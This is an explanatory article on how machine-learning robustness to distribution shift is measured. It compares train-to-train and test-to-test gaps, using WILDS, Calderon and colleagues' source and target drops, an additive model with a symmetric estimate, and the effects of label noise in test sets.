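# Train-to-Train and Test-to-Test Comparisons in Measuring Robustness to Distribution Shift

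## What is a drop under distribution shift measured against?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model trains on and the data it is later tested or used on. Models usually lose accuracy under such a shift, and researchers call a model robust if it loses little. They measure the loss as a drop, which is a reference score, called the in-distribution (ID) score, minus the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which the model gets on data unlike its training data. Researchers have little choice about the OOD score, but they can obtain the reference score in several ways, and the drop can grow, shrink or even change sign depending on which they choose.

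Wheat breeders photograph their fields from above and have a model draw a box around every head, the ear that carries the grain, because the number of heads per unit of area is the main component of a field's potential yield. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained such a model for *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. They trained it on photographs from five European countries and tested it on photographs from North America and Australia. Its accuracy dropped by about 26 points measured against one reference score and about 14 points measured against another.

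Some of the wheat varieties, cameras and growing conditions overseas were absent from the European images, and a study of robustness aims to measure the effect of that absence. But farmers also sow more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads hide one another, which makes the task harder for any detector, including one trained on images from the same fields. Koh and colleagues offer density as an illustration, not as a measured cause. Their counts work out at about 45 heads per training image and 47 per test image, so density alone is unlikely to explain much in this dataset. David, Serouart and colleagues (2021), whose *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021* is the source of the photographs, report that human labelling also becomes more erratic once ripening heads bend and overlap.

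### Training, testing and domains

Let *x* be an input, such as a photograph, and *y* its correct label. A distribution *P* over pairs (*x*, *y*) describes how often each kind of example occurs, and a loss function ℓ measures how far the prediction *f*(*x*) of a model *f* lies from *y*. Ideally one would choose the model with the smallest expected loss over *P*, known as the risk. Nobody can compute that. In medicine, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out, it would mean having seen all possible patients. Ordinary training instead minimises the average loss over the *n* training examples:

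$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this average the empirical risk, and the procedure goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation.

A model can reach a low average loss on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers keep some labelled examples out of training, called held-out data, and score the model on those. If the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the model's future inputs, the score is a fair forecast of its performance on them. That condition is hard to meet even on purpose. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that was carefully built to resemble the original. Accuracy was still much lower on the new test set.

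In practice, the two distributions often differ for simpler reasons. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to WILDS gives the example of a diagnosis model that is trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used at many others. Each hospital is a domain, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. In their study of language models, *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) formally define a domain as a joint distribution over inputs and labels, but acknowledge that the term has no clear and consistent definition in their field. Someone has to decide where one domain ends and the next begins. In the 2020 version of the wheat dataset, a domain was one location and one sensor. David and colleagues then narrowed it to a single photographic session, because wheat changes its appearance as it ripens. The narrower definition and the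 new images they added brought the number of domains to 47.

Koh and colleagues describe both the training distribution and the test distribution as mixtures of such domains. If domain *d* has the distribution $P_d$, then

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

where the weights *q* give each domain's share. The domains themselves stay as they are, and a shift is a change in the weights.

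That change can take two forms. In domain generalization, none of the test domains appear in the training data. The wheat detector is an example, as is a tumour classifier in WILDS that trains on tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in a different proportion. For instance, a classifier of toxic online comments has few training comments that mention certain demographic groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and errors on a rare group add little to it, so a model can do well overall while doing badly on that group. Researchers therefore usually judge a model under subpopulation shift by its performance on the worst group. Some datasets combine the two forms. The land-use dataset in WILDS has training satellite images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards, so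 the test years are new, but the world regions also occur in training, in uneven proportions.

### Two meanings of "in-distribution"

With a single dataset, the reference score is easy to define. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the natural procedure, which is to split the data at random into training and test sets and report accuracy on the test set. When the training and test domains differ, "in-distribution" only requires that the reference model's training data match its test data, so both can come from the training domains or both from the test domains.

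Write *s*(A → B) for the score of a model that trains on A and takes its test on B. The two gaps are then:

- train-to-train gap = *s*(train → train) − *s*(train → test)
- test-to-test gap = *s*(test → test) − *s*(train → test)

The train-to-train gap compares one model on two sets of test data, and the test-to-test gap compares two models on one set. Calderon and colleagues call them the source drop and the target drop, and use invented numbers to show how much they can differ. A model trained on domain A scores 90 there and 75 on domain B, a source drop of 15 points. A model trained on B scores only 80 on B, so the target drop is 5. On a third domain, C, the model trained on A again scores 75, but a model trained on C scores only 70. The source drop is still 15, while the target drop is minus 5 because the model trained on A does better on C than the one trained there.

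Koh and colleagues argue that the reference score should be measured on the test distribution. They write that comparing *s*(train → train) with *s*(train → test) "does not control for the data distribution on which the model is evaluated". The test data differ from the training data, but they may also be harder or easier in themselves. If wheat heads were harder to pick out in the overseas fields, a detector trained only on overseas images would also score low there, and the train-to-train gap would overstate the effect of the shift. Evaluating both models on the same images means that the images' difficulty affects both scores, but the two models are then trained on different data.

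### The five references in WILDS

A benchmark has to settle on something it can actually compute, and Koh and colleagues set out five ways of obtaining a reference score.

The *train-to-train* comparison uses the same model for both scores, evaluating it on the OOD test data and on held-out data from its training domains. The *test-to-test* comparison trains a second model on data from the test domains and evaluates both models on the same OOD test data. A fair test-to-test comparison needs as many training examples for the second model as for the first, and the WILDS datasets do not have enough data from the test domains. The wheat test domains contain 1,434 images in all, fewer than half of the 2,943 in the training set.

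The *mixed-to-test* setting is the practical substitute, in which the second model trains on a mixture of training-domain and test-domain data and is tested only on the test domains. For wheat, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training examples with a random half of every test session, keeping the training set the same size, and tested on the other half. Because such a model has to fit both kinds of data, it may score lower than a model trained only on the test domains, but it does show whether one model can fit both.

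The *average* setting is used for subpopulation shift. It compares a model's score on its worst group, which serves as the OOD score, with the same model's overall average. Koh and colleagues treat this as a special case of train-to-train. Their toxicity classifier averaged 92.2 percent but got 56.0 percent on its worst group. They note that part of this gap may reflect a harder task, because human raters may disagree more often about comments that mention a particular group. They could not check this by training on one group alone because some groups have too little data. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4 percent of the training data.

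In a *random split*, researchers combine the training and test data, shuffle the pool, and divide it again, keeping the training set at its original size. The reference model is then tested on examples from every domain in the pool.

| Reference | Reference model trains on | Reference model's test data | Same test data as for the OOD score? | WILDS datasets with this reference in the main results |
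|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | training domains | training domains, held out | no | camera-trap animals, tumour slides, code completion |
| Test-to-test | test domains | test domains | yes | none |
| Mixed-to-test | training and test domains | test domains | yes | wheat heads, cell images, land use, poverty |
| Average | the usual training data | all groups, not the worst one | no | toxic comments, product reviews |
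| Random split | random part of the pool | another random part of the pool | no | molecules |

Only test-to-test and mixed-to-test comparisons keep the test data fixed. So even the benchmark whose makers argue for a fixed test distribution has one in only four of its ten datasets.

Elsewhere, train-to-train comparisons dominate. According to Calderon and colleagues, most work on language models reports only the source drop. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025), which studies models for data in the form of networks, defines its gap as ID test accuracy minus OOD test accuracy and describes the metric as common in language and vision research. Train-to-train comparisons are popular because they require only one trained model and no labelled training data from the test domains. Such data is often unavailable. Calderon and colleagues note that many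 benchmarks provide only a test set for their target domains, and someone about to use a model in a new setting may have no labels from it.

Besides being convenient, the train-to-train comparison can be justified when a dataset has many domains and they are randomly assigned to training or test. Neither set of domains should then be harder than the other, so the train-to-train gap should be close to the test-to-test gap. Koh and colleagues rely on this argument for their 323 camera traps and 8,421 code repositories. They also report the train-to-train gap for the tumour slides, which come from only five hospitals, too few for the argument to apply.

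### How far the score will fall, and why

The train-to-train gap is the right measure for a reader who wants to know how far a model will fall below its reported score on unfamiliar data, because the reported score is usually the held-out score from the training domains. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) describes a 2026 contest to map damage to individual buildings, in which the teams that led during development lost 70 to 86 percent of their scores on two events that the development data did not include. The team that scored highest on the familiar events fell from 0.513 to 0.069. Whether the new events were harder to map or merely new makes no difference to a relief agency that expects to use such a model after the next disaster.

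The choice of baseline matters to anyone who wants to know how much of the drop the shift itself caused. The contest results are not enough to determine this. The two new events may have been difficult for any model, and the development scores were probably too high, since teams could submit up to 20 times a day against the same held-out set and tune their models to it. Separating these causes would require, among other things, a model trained on labelled images of the two new events.

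Researchers often treat the two questions as one. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents the ID-OOD gap as a measure of "the drop in generalization capability due to the distribution shift". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) goes further and defines the shift by the gap. It treats a classifier's much higher loss on one distribution than on another as evidence of a significant shift, although it also offers measures that compare the distributions directly.

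A drop in accuracy can come from a harder test as well as from a distribution shift, which is easiest to see when the test is harder by design. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) covers language models that train on deductive puzzles up to a certain difficulty. It treats harder puzzles as out-of-distribution and calls the difference in accuracy the generalization gap. But accuracy also generally declined with difficulty in zero-shot tests, before the models had trained on any of the puzzles, so some of the gap existed before there was a training distribution to shift from.

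The best response to a drop depends on its cause. If a wheat detector fails overseas because it trained on too few varieties, more varied photographs or a better training method may help. If leaves hide the wheat heads, neither will help much, and the money would be better spent on other camera angles. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) considers a similar decision about a model that performs worse in Maryland, where collecting more training data would be expensive. It divides the drop between a change in the inputs and a change in how labels depend on them.

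## Why do the train-to-train and test-to-test gaps differ?

Both gaps subtract the same OOD score, so any difference between them comes from the reference scores. Calderon and colleagues express this as an identity. They call the training domain the source and the test domain the target, and write SS for the ID score on the source, TT for the ID score on the target and ST for the OOD score. The source drop (SD) and target drop (TD) are then

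$$SD = SS - ST, \qquad TD = TT - ST$$

Subtracting one equation from the other removes ST and leaves

$$SD = TD + (SS - TT)$$

The term in brackets, the in-domain difference, is positive when a model trained and tested on the source does better than one trained and tested on the target. It does not include ST, so it does not measure how well any model transfers.

In their example, the in-domain difference is 10 points for the shift from domain A to domain B and 20 points for the shift from A to domain C. The same source drop of 15 points therefore corresponds to a target drop of 5 points on B and minus 5 points on C.

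Calderon and colleagues sort shifts into four scenarios by the signs of the two gaps. An appendix extends the example to all six shifts among the three domains, and every scenario occurs at least once:

| Shift | SS | TT | ST | SD (train-to-train) | TD (test-to-test) | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| B to C | 80 | 70 | 65 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
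| A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
| C to A | 70 | 90 | 80 | −10 | 10 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 70 | 80 | 75 | −5 | 5 | Unobserved |
| B to A | 80 | 90 | 95 | −15 | −5 | No Challenge |

In the Classic scenario, the model scores lower on the new domain than on its original one, and lower than a model trained on the new domain. In the Observed scenario, its score also falls on the new domain, but a model trained there would do even worse. A train-to-train comparison fails to detect the problem only in the Unobserved scenario, where a model trained on C improves from 70 to 80 when tested on A, but a model trained on A would score 90. In the No Challenge scenario, the model's score rises on the new domain and exceeds that of a model trained there.

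In the Observed and No Challenge scenarios, a model trained elsewhere beats one trained on the test domain itself. Random variation between training runs can produce this when the shift has little effect. Calderon and colleagues also give an example from mathematics, in which a model trained on graduate problems may solve elementary ones better than a model trained only on elementary ones. In the other direction, a model trained on elementary problems may be able to answer some warm-up questions in a graduate problem set, while a model trained on the graduate set fails to learn even the basics because the set is too hard.

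### Why the averages agree

Reversing a shift swaps SS and TT, so the in-domain difference changes sign. If researchers test every pair of domains in both directions, these differences cancel, and the average source drop equals the average target drop. In the table above, both averages are 2.5 points.

The agreement depends on including every shift. Across only the three shifts towards a harder domain (A to B, A to C and B to C), the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop less than 2. Calderon and colleagues warn that studies of language models often have a similar imbalance, since they train on ordinary text and test on deliberately difficult collections. A benchmark with fixed training and test domains has the same problem, because it contains no reverse shifts to cancel the difference.

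### What each gap contains besides the cost of the shift

A low in-domain score can mean that a domain's examples are hard to get right, or that its data make a poor training set. The identity does not separate the two. A simple additive model does, though it is a simplification for the sake of exposition and real scores follow it only loosely. Suppose that the score of a model trained on domain *i* and tested on domain *j* is

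$$s(i \to j) = m + a_i + b_j - d \quad \text{if } i \neq j, \qquad s(i \to i) = m + a_i + b_i$$

Here *m* is a typical score, $a_i$ is the training value of domain *i* (how good a model its data produce), $b_j$ is the ease of testing on domain *j*, and *d* is the cost of the shift, which is what a study of robustness wants to know. For a shift from *i* to *j*, the gaps are

- train-to-train: $s(i \to i) - s(i \to j) = d + b_i - b_j$
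- test-to-test: $s(j \to j) - s(i \to j) = d + a_j - a_i$

The train-to-train comparison uses one model, so its training value cancels, but the gap still includes any difference in ease between the two test sets. The test-to-test comparison uses one test set, so ease cancels, but the gap still includes any difference in training value between the two domains. The train-to-train gap therefore equals *d* only if the test sets are equally easy, and the test-to-test gap equals *d* only if the domains have the same training value.

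Let *m* be 80 and *d* be 6. Domain 1 has training value 0 and ease 5, and domain 2 has training value −4 and ease −5, so domain 2 is both harder to test on and worse to train on. The model gives these scores:

| | Tested on domain 1 | Tested on domain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on domain 1 | 85 | 69 |
| Trained on domain 2 | 75 | 71 |

From domain 1 to domain 2, the train-to-train gap is 16 points and the test-to-test gap is 2. From domain 2 to domain 1, the train-to-train gap is −4 and the test-to-test gap is 10. The shift itself lowers performance by 6 points in all four comparisons.

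Taking the average of the two gaps for one direction does not help. It gives 9 points one way and 3 the other. Using both directions does:

$$\frac{SS + TT - ST - TS}{2} = d$$

where TS is the score of a model that trains on the target and tests on the source. Each domain now supplies its training value once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and likewise its ease, so only the cost is left. In the example, (85 + 71 − 69 − 75) / 2 = 6. This symmetric estimate also equals the average of the two train-to-train gaps, 16 and −4, and the average of the two test-to-test gaps, 2 and 10. The cost may differ from one pair of domains to the next, since the formula only uses scores from the pair in question. Applied to Calderon and colleagues' table it gives 0 for A and B, 2.5 for A and C, and 5 for B and C.

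The true cost does not always lie between the two gaps. It does in the example only because domain 2 is both harder to test on and worse to train on. Swapping the training values makes the harder domain the better one to train on. The gaps from domain 1 to domain 2 then become 16 and 10, both larger than the true cost, and the gaps from domain 2 to domain 1 become −4 and 2, both smaller.

There is some evidence of domains like this. In *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia detectors on each of five collections of chest X-rays and tested them on the other four. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random normal one. Kermany, a collection of children's X-rays from one medical centre, was among the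 easiest to test on and was the worst to train on. A collection from rural Bangladesh was the hardest to test on and among the best to train on.

Part of this pattern comes from how the averages are computed. A collection's average as a training set leaves out its own test images, which lowers the average for easy collections and raises it for hard ones. Average AUC differed by 0.207 between the easiest and the hardest test collections. Under the additive model, that difference alone would spread the training averages over about 0.05 even if all five collections were equally good to train on, and the measured spread was 0.077. After a correction for this, Kermany is still a below-average training set, but the Bangladeshi collection is average at best. Hossain and colleagues also call their analysis exploratory, and the scores come from detectors that had adapted to unlabelled images from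 the test collection. Without adaptation, the tendency of easy collections to make poor training sets was weaker and not statistically significant.

The additive model also helps to interpret a theorem in Calderon and colleagues' appendix about which gap varies less from shift to shift. They suppose that source and target are drawn independently from the same pool of domains, and prove that the source drop has the larger variance exactly when ST covaries more with TT than with SS. In the additive model, the variance of the source drop is twice the variance of *b*, and that of the target drop is twice the variance of *a*. The condition then means that domains differ more in how easy they are to test on than in how good they are to train on. The X-ray collections fit this condition, and the source drop varied more in all seven of Calderon and colleagues' language tasks. In such cases, a researcher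 who can examine only a few shifts would do better with the test-to-test gap (the target drop), though it still includes the difference in training value between the particular source and target.

### Earlier tables of training sets against test sets

The symmetric estimate uses scores from a table with training sets as rows and test sets as columns, and computer vision researchers were publishing such tables well before WILDS. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained classifiers on each of six well-known image collections to find photographs containing cars or people. They gave every classifier the same number of training examples and tested it on all six collections. They used the rows to measure how well a collection generalises and the columns to measure how easy it is, much like *a* and *b*.

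Their scores are average precision (AP), which measures how well a classifier detects rare positives on a scale from 0 to 100. AP depends on how rare the positives are, but every test set for this task had 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, so rarity does not distort the comparison. For cars, a classifier trained on the PASCAL collection scored 35.2 on PASCAL's test set, and one trained on ImageNet scored 36.0. On ImageNet's test set, the PASCAL classifier scored 43.9 and the ImageNet classifier scored 57.4.

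| Shift | Train-to-train gap | Test-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL to ImageNet | −8.7 | 13.5 |
| ImageNet to PASCAL | 21.4 | −0.8 |

The PASCAL classifier appears to gain from the shift when measured by the train-to-train gap, but to be harmed by it when measured by the test-to-test gap. The ImageNet classifier appears to lose heavily under the first measure and not at all under the second. The symmetric estimate is 6.35 points.

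Torralba and Efros summarised each row by a "percent drop", which compares a classifier's score on its own collection with its average on the other five. This is a train-to-train gap. For the person category, the ImageNet classifier had a drop of −63 percent, because it scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 elsewhere. That average is high because the classifier scored 76.7 on Caltech101 and 61.0 on MSRC, which Torralba and Efros identify as the easiest collections. Classifiers trained on those two collections scored even higher on them, with 99.6 and 78.4 respectively. The ImageNet classifier trails the locally trained one on all five of the other collections, by about 14 points on average.

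They also measured the loss in examples instead of points, by counting how many training photographs from one collection match one photograph from another. On the PASCAL test for cars, a LabelMe photograph was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL photograph. By their calculation, modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 50,000 LabelMe examples. The test set stays fixed while the training data change, so this is a test-to-test comparison, and a low value may reflect poor LabelMe data as well as a mismatch with PASCAL.

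Such tables are still in use. *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* (2025) reports a score for every pair of training and test datasets, averaged over several random splits of the data.

Evolutionary biologists ran into the same difficulty when they studied whether populations adapt to their own habitats. They move plants or animals between sites and measure fitness. The "home vs. away" measure compares a population's fitness at its own site with its fitness at other sites, while "local vs. foreign" compares the residents of a site with newcomers to it. If populations are treated as trained models and sites as test domains, these correspond to the train-to-train and test-to-test gaps, respectively. Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues (2013), in *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, write fitness as the sum of genotype quality, habitat quality and an interaction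 between them. They show that habitat quality confounds "home vs. away" and population quality confounds "local vs. foreign". To remove both effects, they recommend comparing the average fitness of all populations at home with the average fitness of all transplants. With two populations, this is the same calculation as the symmetric estimate.

### When the parts do not add up

The symmetric estimate depends on the assumption that a score is the sum of separate contributions from the training domain and the test domain. Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022) give some support for this assumption in a related setting in *Where to start?*. They fine-tuned a language model on one dataset (the source), then on another (the target), and measured how much the first step improved the final score. Using 22 datasets as both sources and targets, they fitted a formula to these gains with one parameter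 for each source and two for each target, but none for specific pairs. Its mean squared error was 4.2, compared with 9.6 when they shuffled the gains at random. A formula that used only the source had an error of 10.4, and one that used only the target had an error of 8.2. Specific pairs still mattered somewhat. When the target task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, sources of the same type raised scores by 0.63 points on average, while the other two groups of sources lowered them by more than 2.

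The assumption can fail if transfer lowers scores more in one direction than in the other. Unequal scores alone don't show this. In a standard example, models trained on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and adapted to unlabelled images from MNIST (handwritten digits) do much better than models that go the other way. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) lists accuracies of up to 99.3 percent from SVHN to MNIST, but at most 81.7 percent in reverse without problem-specific tuning. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) attributes the difference to the greater variety of SVHN, which should produce a more general model. *Enlarging Discriminative Power by Adding an Extra Class in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) adds that MNIST is easier to classify. The additive model allows for these differences in training value and test difficulty with the same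 transfer loss in each direction.

*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) constructs a case where the accuracy lost under distribution shift depends on the direction of the shift. A model has to find the cut-off on a line where the correct label changes, which is at zero. Examples are spread evenly on both sides of zero in domain Q, but become scarce just above zero in domain P. A model trained on P may therefore place its cut-off too high. This causes few errors on P, where few test examples fall between zero and the cut-off, but more on Q. A model trained on Q finds the cut-off accurately and does well on both.

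The parameter γ in their example controls how quickly the examples thin out. With *n* training examples from P, the error on Q shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/\gamma}$, whereas the error for the three other combinations of training and test distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Ignoring constant factors, 100 examples and a γ of 2 give an accuracy of about 90 percent when training on P and testing on Q, and 99 percent for the other three combinations. Both gaps are 9 points from P to Q and zero from Q to P. The symmetric estimate averages the gaps in the two directions to get 4.5 points, which is wrong for either direction.

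These four scores also fit the additive model perfectly if P is an easy domain with poor training data and the drop due to the shift is 4.5 points in both directions. Any four scores would fit, because the model has four free quantities for a pair of domains: the overall level, the difference in training value, the difference in ease and the drop due to the shift. The model therefore can't be tested with a single pair. With three domains, there are nine scores for six quantities if the drop is the same for every pair, so the model can be partly checked.

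Hanneke and Kpotufe also describe the opposite situation, super-transfer, in which a model learns about the target faster from source data than from target data. This can happen when the source has more examples close to the cut-off or cleaner labels, as when the source is a controlled laboratory and the target is the noisy outside world. With equal amounts of source and target data, the test-to-test gap would then be negative. In the additive model, this happens when the source's advantage in training value exceeds the performance lost to the shift.

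Additivity also fails when domains call for different features. Under additivity, the difference in score between two training sets would be the same on every test set that belongs to neither. In Torralba and Efros's car results, classifiers trained on SUN09, a collection of whole scenes, and on ImageNet, which mostly shows single objects, scored 29.5 and 29.6 on LabelMe, another collection of scenes. On MSRC, which centres on objects, they scored 21.9 and 42.7. The value of SUN09 as training data therefore depends on the test set. The limits of the scale can also break additivity, since a model that scores 97 out of 100 on an easy domain has little room to gain from better training data.

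The extreme case is a pair of domains that no single model can serve. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave this idea a precise form. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a model *h* on the source and on the target. The ideal joint hypothesis is the model, among all those the training method could choose, with the smallest sum of the two errors, and λ is that smallest sum. They prove that, apart from a term for sampling error, every model satisfies

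$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$$

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the inputs of the two domains differ, based on how often pairs of the available models disagree. It is twice the largest difference between the source and target disagreement rates for any pair. Subtracting $\varepsilon_S(h)$ from both sides leaves the train-to-train gap, measured in errors, on the left, so the theorem puts an upper limit on that gap. If λ is large, no available model does well on both domains, and we can't expect training on the source alone to produce a good model for the target.

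Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained on some users' email and given to a new user. Their method assumes that users broadly agree on what spam is. But suppose one user wants newsletters and another considers them spam. A filter made for either user misclassifies 2 percent of that user's messages, while the best shared filter misclassifies 10 percent of each user's. Then λ, the sum of the shared filter's two error rates, is 20 points. Of these, 4 would remain even if the users agreed, because no filter is perfect for either of them, and the other 16 come from the conflict. More email from the first user would improve the filter for that user but would not resolve the conflict, so the value of that email as training data depends on who receives the filter.

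A researcher can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Estimating λ requires labelled data from both domains, as does measuring the test-to-test gap.

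## How do noise and data quality within a domain change its scores?

The task and the way people collected and labelled the data both affect how easy a domain is to test on and how useful its data are for training. Wrong test labels, inputs that lack information, rare positives and small samples all change a model's score on a domain, and mainly distort the train-to-train gap. Wrong training labels make a domain's data less useful for training, and mainly distort the test-to-test gap.

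### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose a task has two classes and a model's true accuracy is α. Annotators mislabel a fraction *e* of the test examples, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model gets credit when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong. Its observed accuracy is therefore

$$\alpha(1-e) + (1-\alpha)e = \alpha - e(2\alpha - 1)$$

A model that is 90 percent accurate in two domains scores 88.4 percent where 2 percent of the test labels are wrong, and 80.4 percent where 12 percent are wrong. The train-to-train gap would be 8 points, even though the model is equally good in both domains. A perfect model would score only 1 − *e*, where *e* is the fraction of wrong labels. This upper limit, called the noise ceiling, is 98 percent in the first domain and 88 percent in the second.

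In a test-to-test comparison, both models are scored against the same wrong labels. Random label errors therefore cannot create a gap between the models, but with two classes they multiply a true gap by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the label error rate. At an error rate of 12 percent, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.6. Anyone who knows *e* can recover a model's true accuracy, α = (observed accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). With many classes, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label, so the observed accuracy is close to α(1 − *e*).

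### What audits have found

Label noise can distort a comparison between domains only if error rates differ between them, and audits suggest that they often do. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets and showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it.

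Later audits have found large differences in data quality within a single collection. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviews all 400,000 pages of a benchmark of scanned documents from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) covers three datasets of social media posts, one labelled for the writer's stance on a topic. *Jais 3* (2026) describes how the developers of this Arabic-centred language model checked their Arabic benchmarks and removed the faulty questions.

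| Audit | Data | Overall error rate | Error rates in two parts of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | ten datasets of images, text and audio | at least 3.3% on average | handwritten digits 0.15%, sketches 10.12% |
| Larson and Leach | scanned documents in 16 categories | about 10.5% | résumés 1.5%, letters 31.3% |
| *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* | posts labelled for stance | 31.7% | posts on atheism 29.3%, on feminism 43.9% |
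| *Jais 3* | Arabic benchmarks | 5.3% of questions removed | AraDiCE-Culture 0.6%, MedAraBench 18.2% |

The overall rates are not comparable because each audit defines errors differently. Even for a single dataset, the estimate depends on the method. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in about 6 percent of ImageNet's validation labels, but put the true figure closer to 20 percent after experts also reviewed unflagged images.

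Differences within one audit are more informative. If the stance labels had only two classes and the labeling mistakes were independent of the model, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90 percent on both topics would score about 67 percent on the atheism posts and 55 percent on the feminism posts. A study that treated topics as domains would report a 12-point drop even though no shift had harmed the model. A similar problem arises when the domains are languages. According to *Jais 3*, translated benchmarks are particularly prone to errors because translation can change which answer is correct, so a model may lose points on a translated test for reasons unrelated to its command of the language.

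### Mistakes that models learn

Annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as regularly filing one kind of document under the wrong category. If the training labels contain the same mistakes, a model can learn them and get credit for repeating them on the test. Let α now be the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled test examples, and *m* the share of mislabelled ones on which it gives the same wrong label. The observed accuracy is

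$$(1-e)\,\alpha + e\,m$$

Suppose 12 percent of labels are wrong. If a two-class model is right on 90 percent of the correctly labeled examples (α) and reproduces the wrong label on 95 percent of the mislabeled ones (*m*), it scores 90.6 percent, but its true accuracy is 79.8 percent.

Something like this has happened with the scanned documents. If the labelling errors were independent of the models, even a perfect model would score only about 89.5 percent, but the best reported accuracy is 98.8 percent. A model with that score differs from only 1.2 percent of the test labels, so if the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, the model must be repeating almost nine in ten of the wrong labels. Duplicates make this easier, since Larson and Leach found that 35.2 percent of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

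Clean data can still give higher scores. When Larson and Leach corrected the labels, removed the duplicates and fixed several other defects, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before. Learned mistakes therefore raise a model's score above its true accuracy, but not necessarily above what it would score on a clean benchmark.

Larger models may be better at learning mistakes in a dataset's labels. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet classifiers on only the images whose labels crowd workers had corrected. NASNet-large, a large network, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. On the full validation set, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking.

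If a model learns its annotators' mistakes, the train-to-train gap widens when the new domain's annotators do not make the same ones. The model loses the points it gained by repeating those mistakes in its own domain, and the loss looks like a failure to generalise. This probably explains only a small part of the drop for the scanned documents. Image-only models trained on them lost up to 28 points on documents from other sources, but models that read the text lost only 3 to 4 points after training on the same labels.

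### Test sets made from failures

Many hard test sets consist of examples that earlier models got wrong. Because a correct prediction is marked wrong when the label is wrong, these test sets also pick up mislabelled examples. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two teams had relabelled by hand. The first relabelling implies that 11.1 percent of the original labels are wrong, and the second implies 15.7 percent. By the first relabelling, 61 percent of the images that all 66 of Guo's standard classifiers got wrong were mislabelled.

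Guo expresses the share of wrong labels among the selected images as

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where π is the share of wrong labels in the original pool, *f* the share of all images that the selection keeps, and *c* the share of mislabelled images that it keeps. The 66 classifiers kept 3.8 percent of the pool. Solving for *c* shows that about 21 percent of the mislabelled images survived, against fewer than 2 percent of the correctly labelled ones.

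ImageNet-Hard is a published test set of this kind. Half of its images come from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32 percent of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. For ImageNet-A, another test set of model failures, the estimate was 10 percent, about the same as for ImageNet itself. The ImageNet-A estimate depends on one annotator, who could decide on only 140 of 200 images. The rate is plausibly lower because people picked out clear images of single objects for ImageNet-A after the failure test.

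Correcting the labels of such a test set can leave a score almost unchanged. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy went from 64.3 to 65.3 percent when Guo accepted only the classes that annotators had found in each image. The model gained credit for 26 percent of the answers previously marked wrong, but lost credit for 13 percent of those previously marked correct because they named an object that was not in the image.

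Conclusions about robustness can change more. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy expected from its ID score. For 22 models trained on image-text pairs, Guo's corrections raised average effective robustness on all of ImageNet-Hard from −3.7 to +2.1 points, turning an apparent weakness into a strength. People had relabelled the ImageNet half of the dataset, and two AI models acting as judges supplied the corrections for the rest. On the half relabelled by people, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative, so the change of sign is less certain than the rise.

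### Images with more than one right answer

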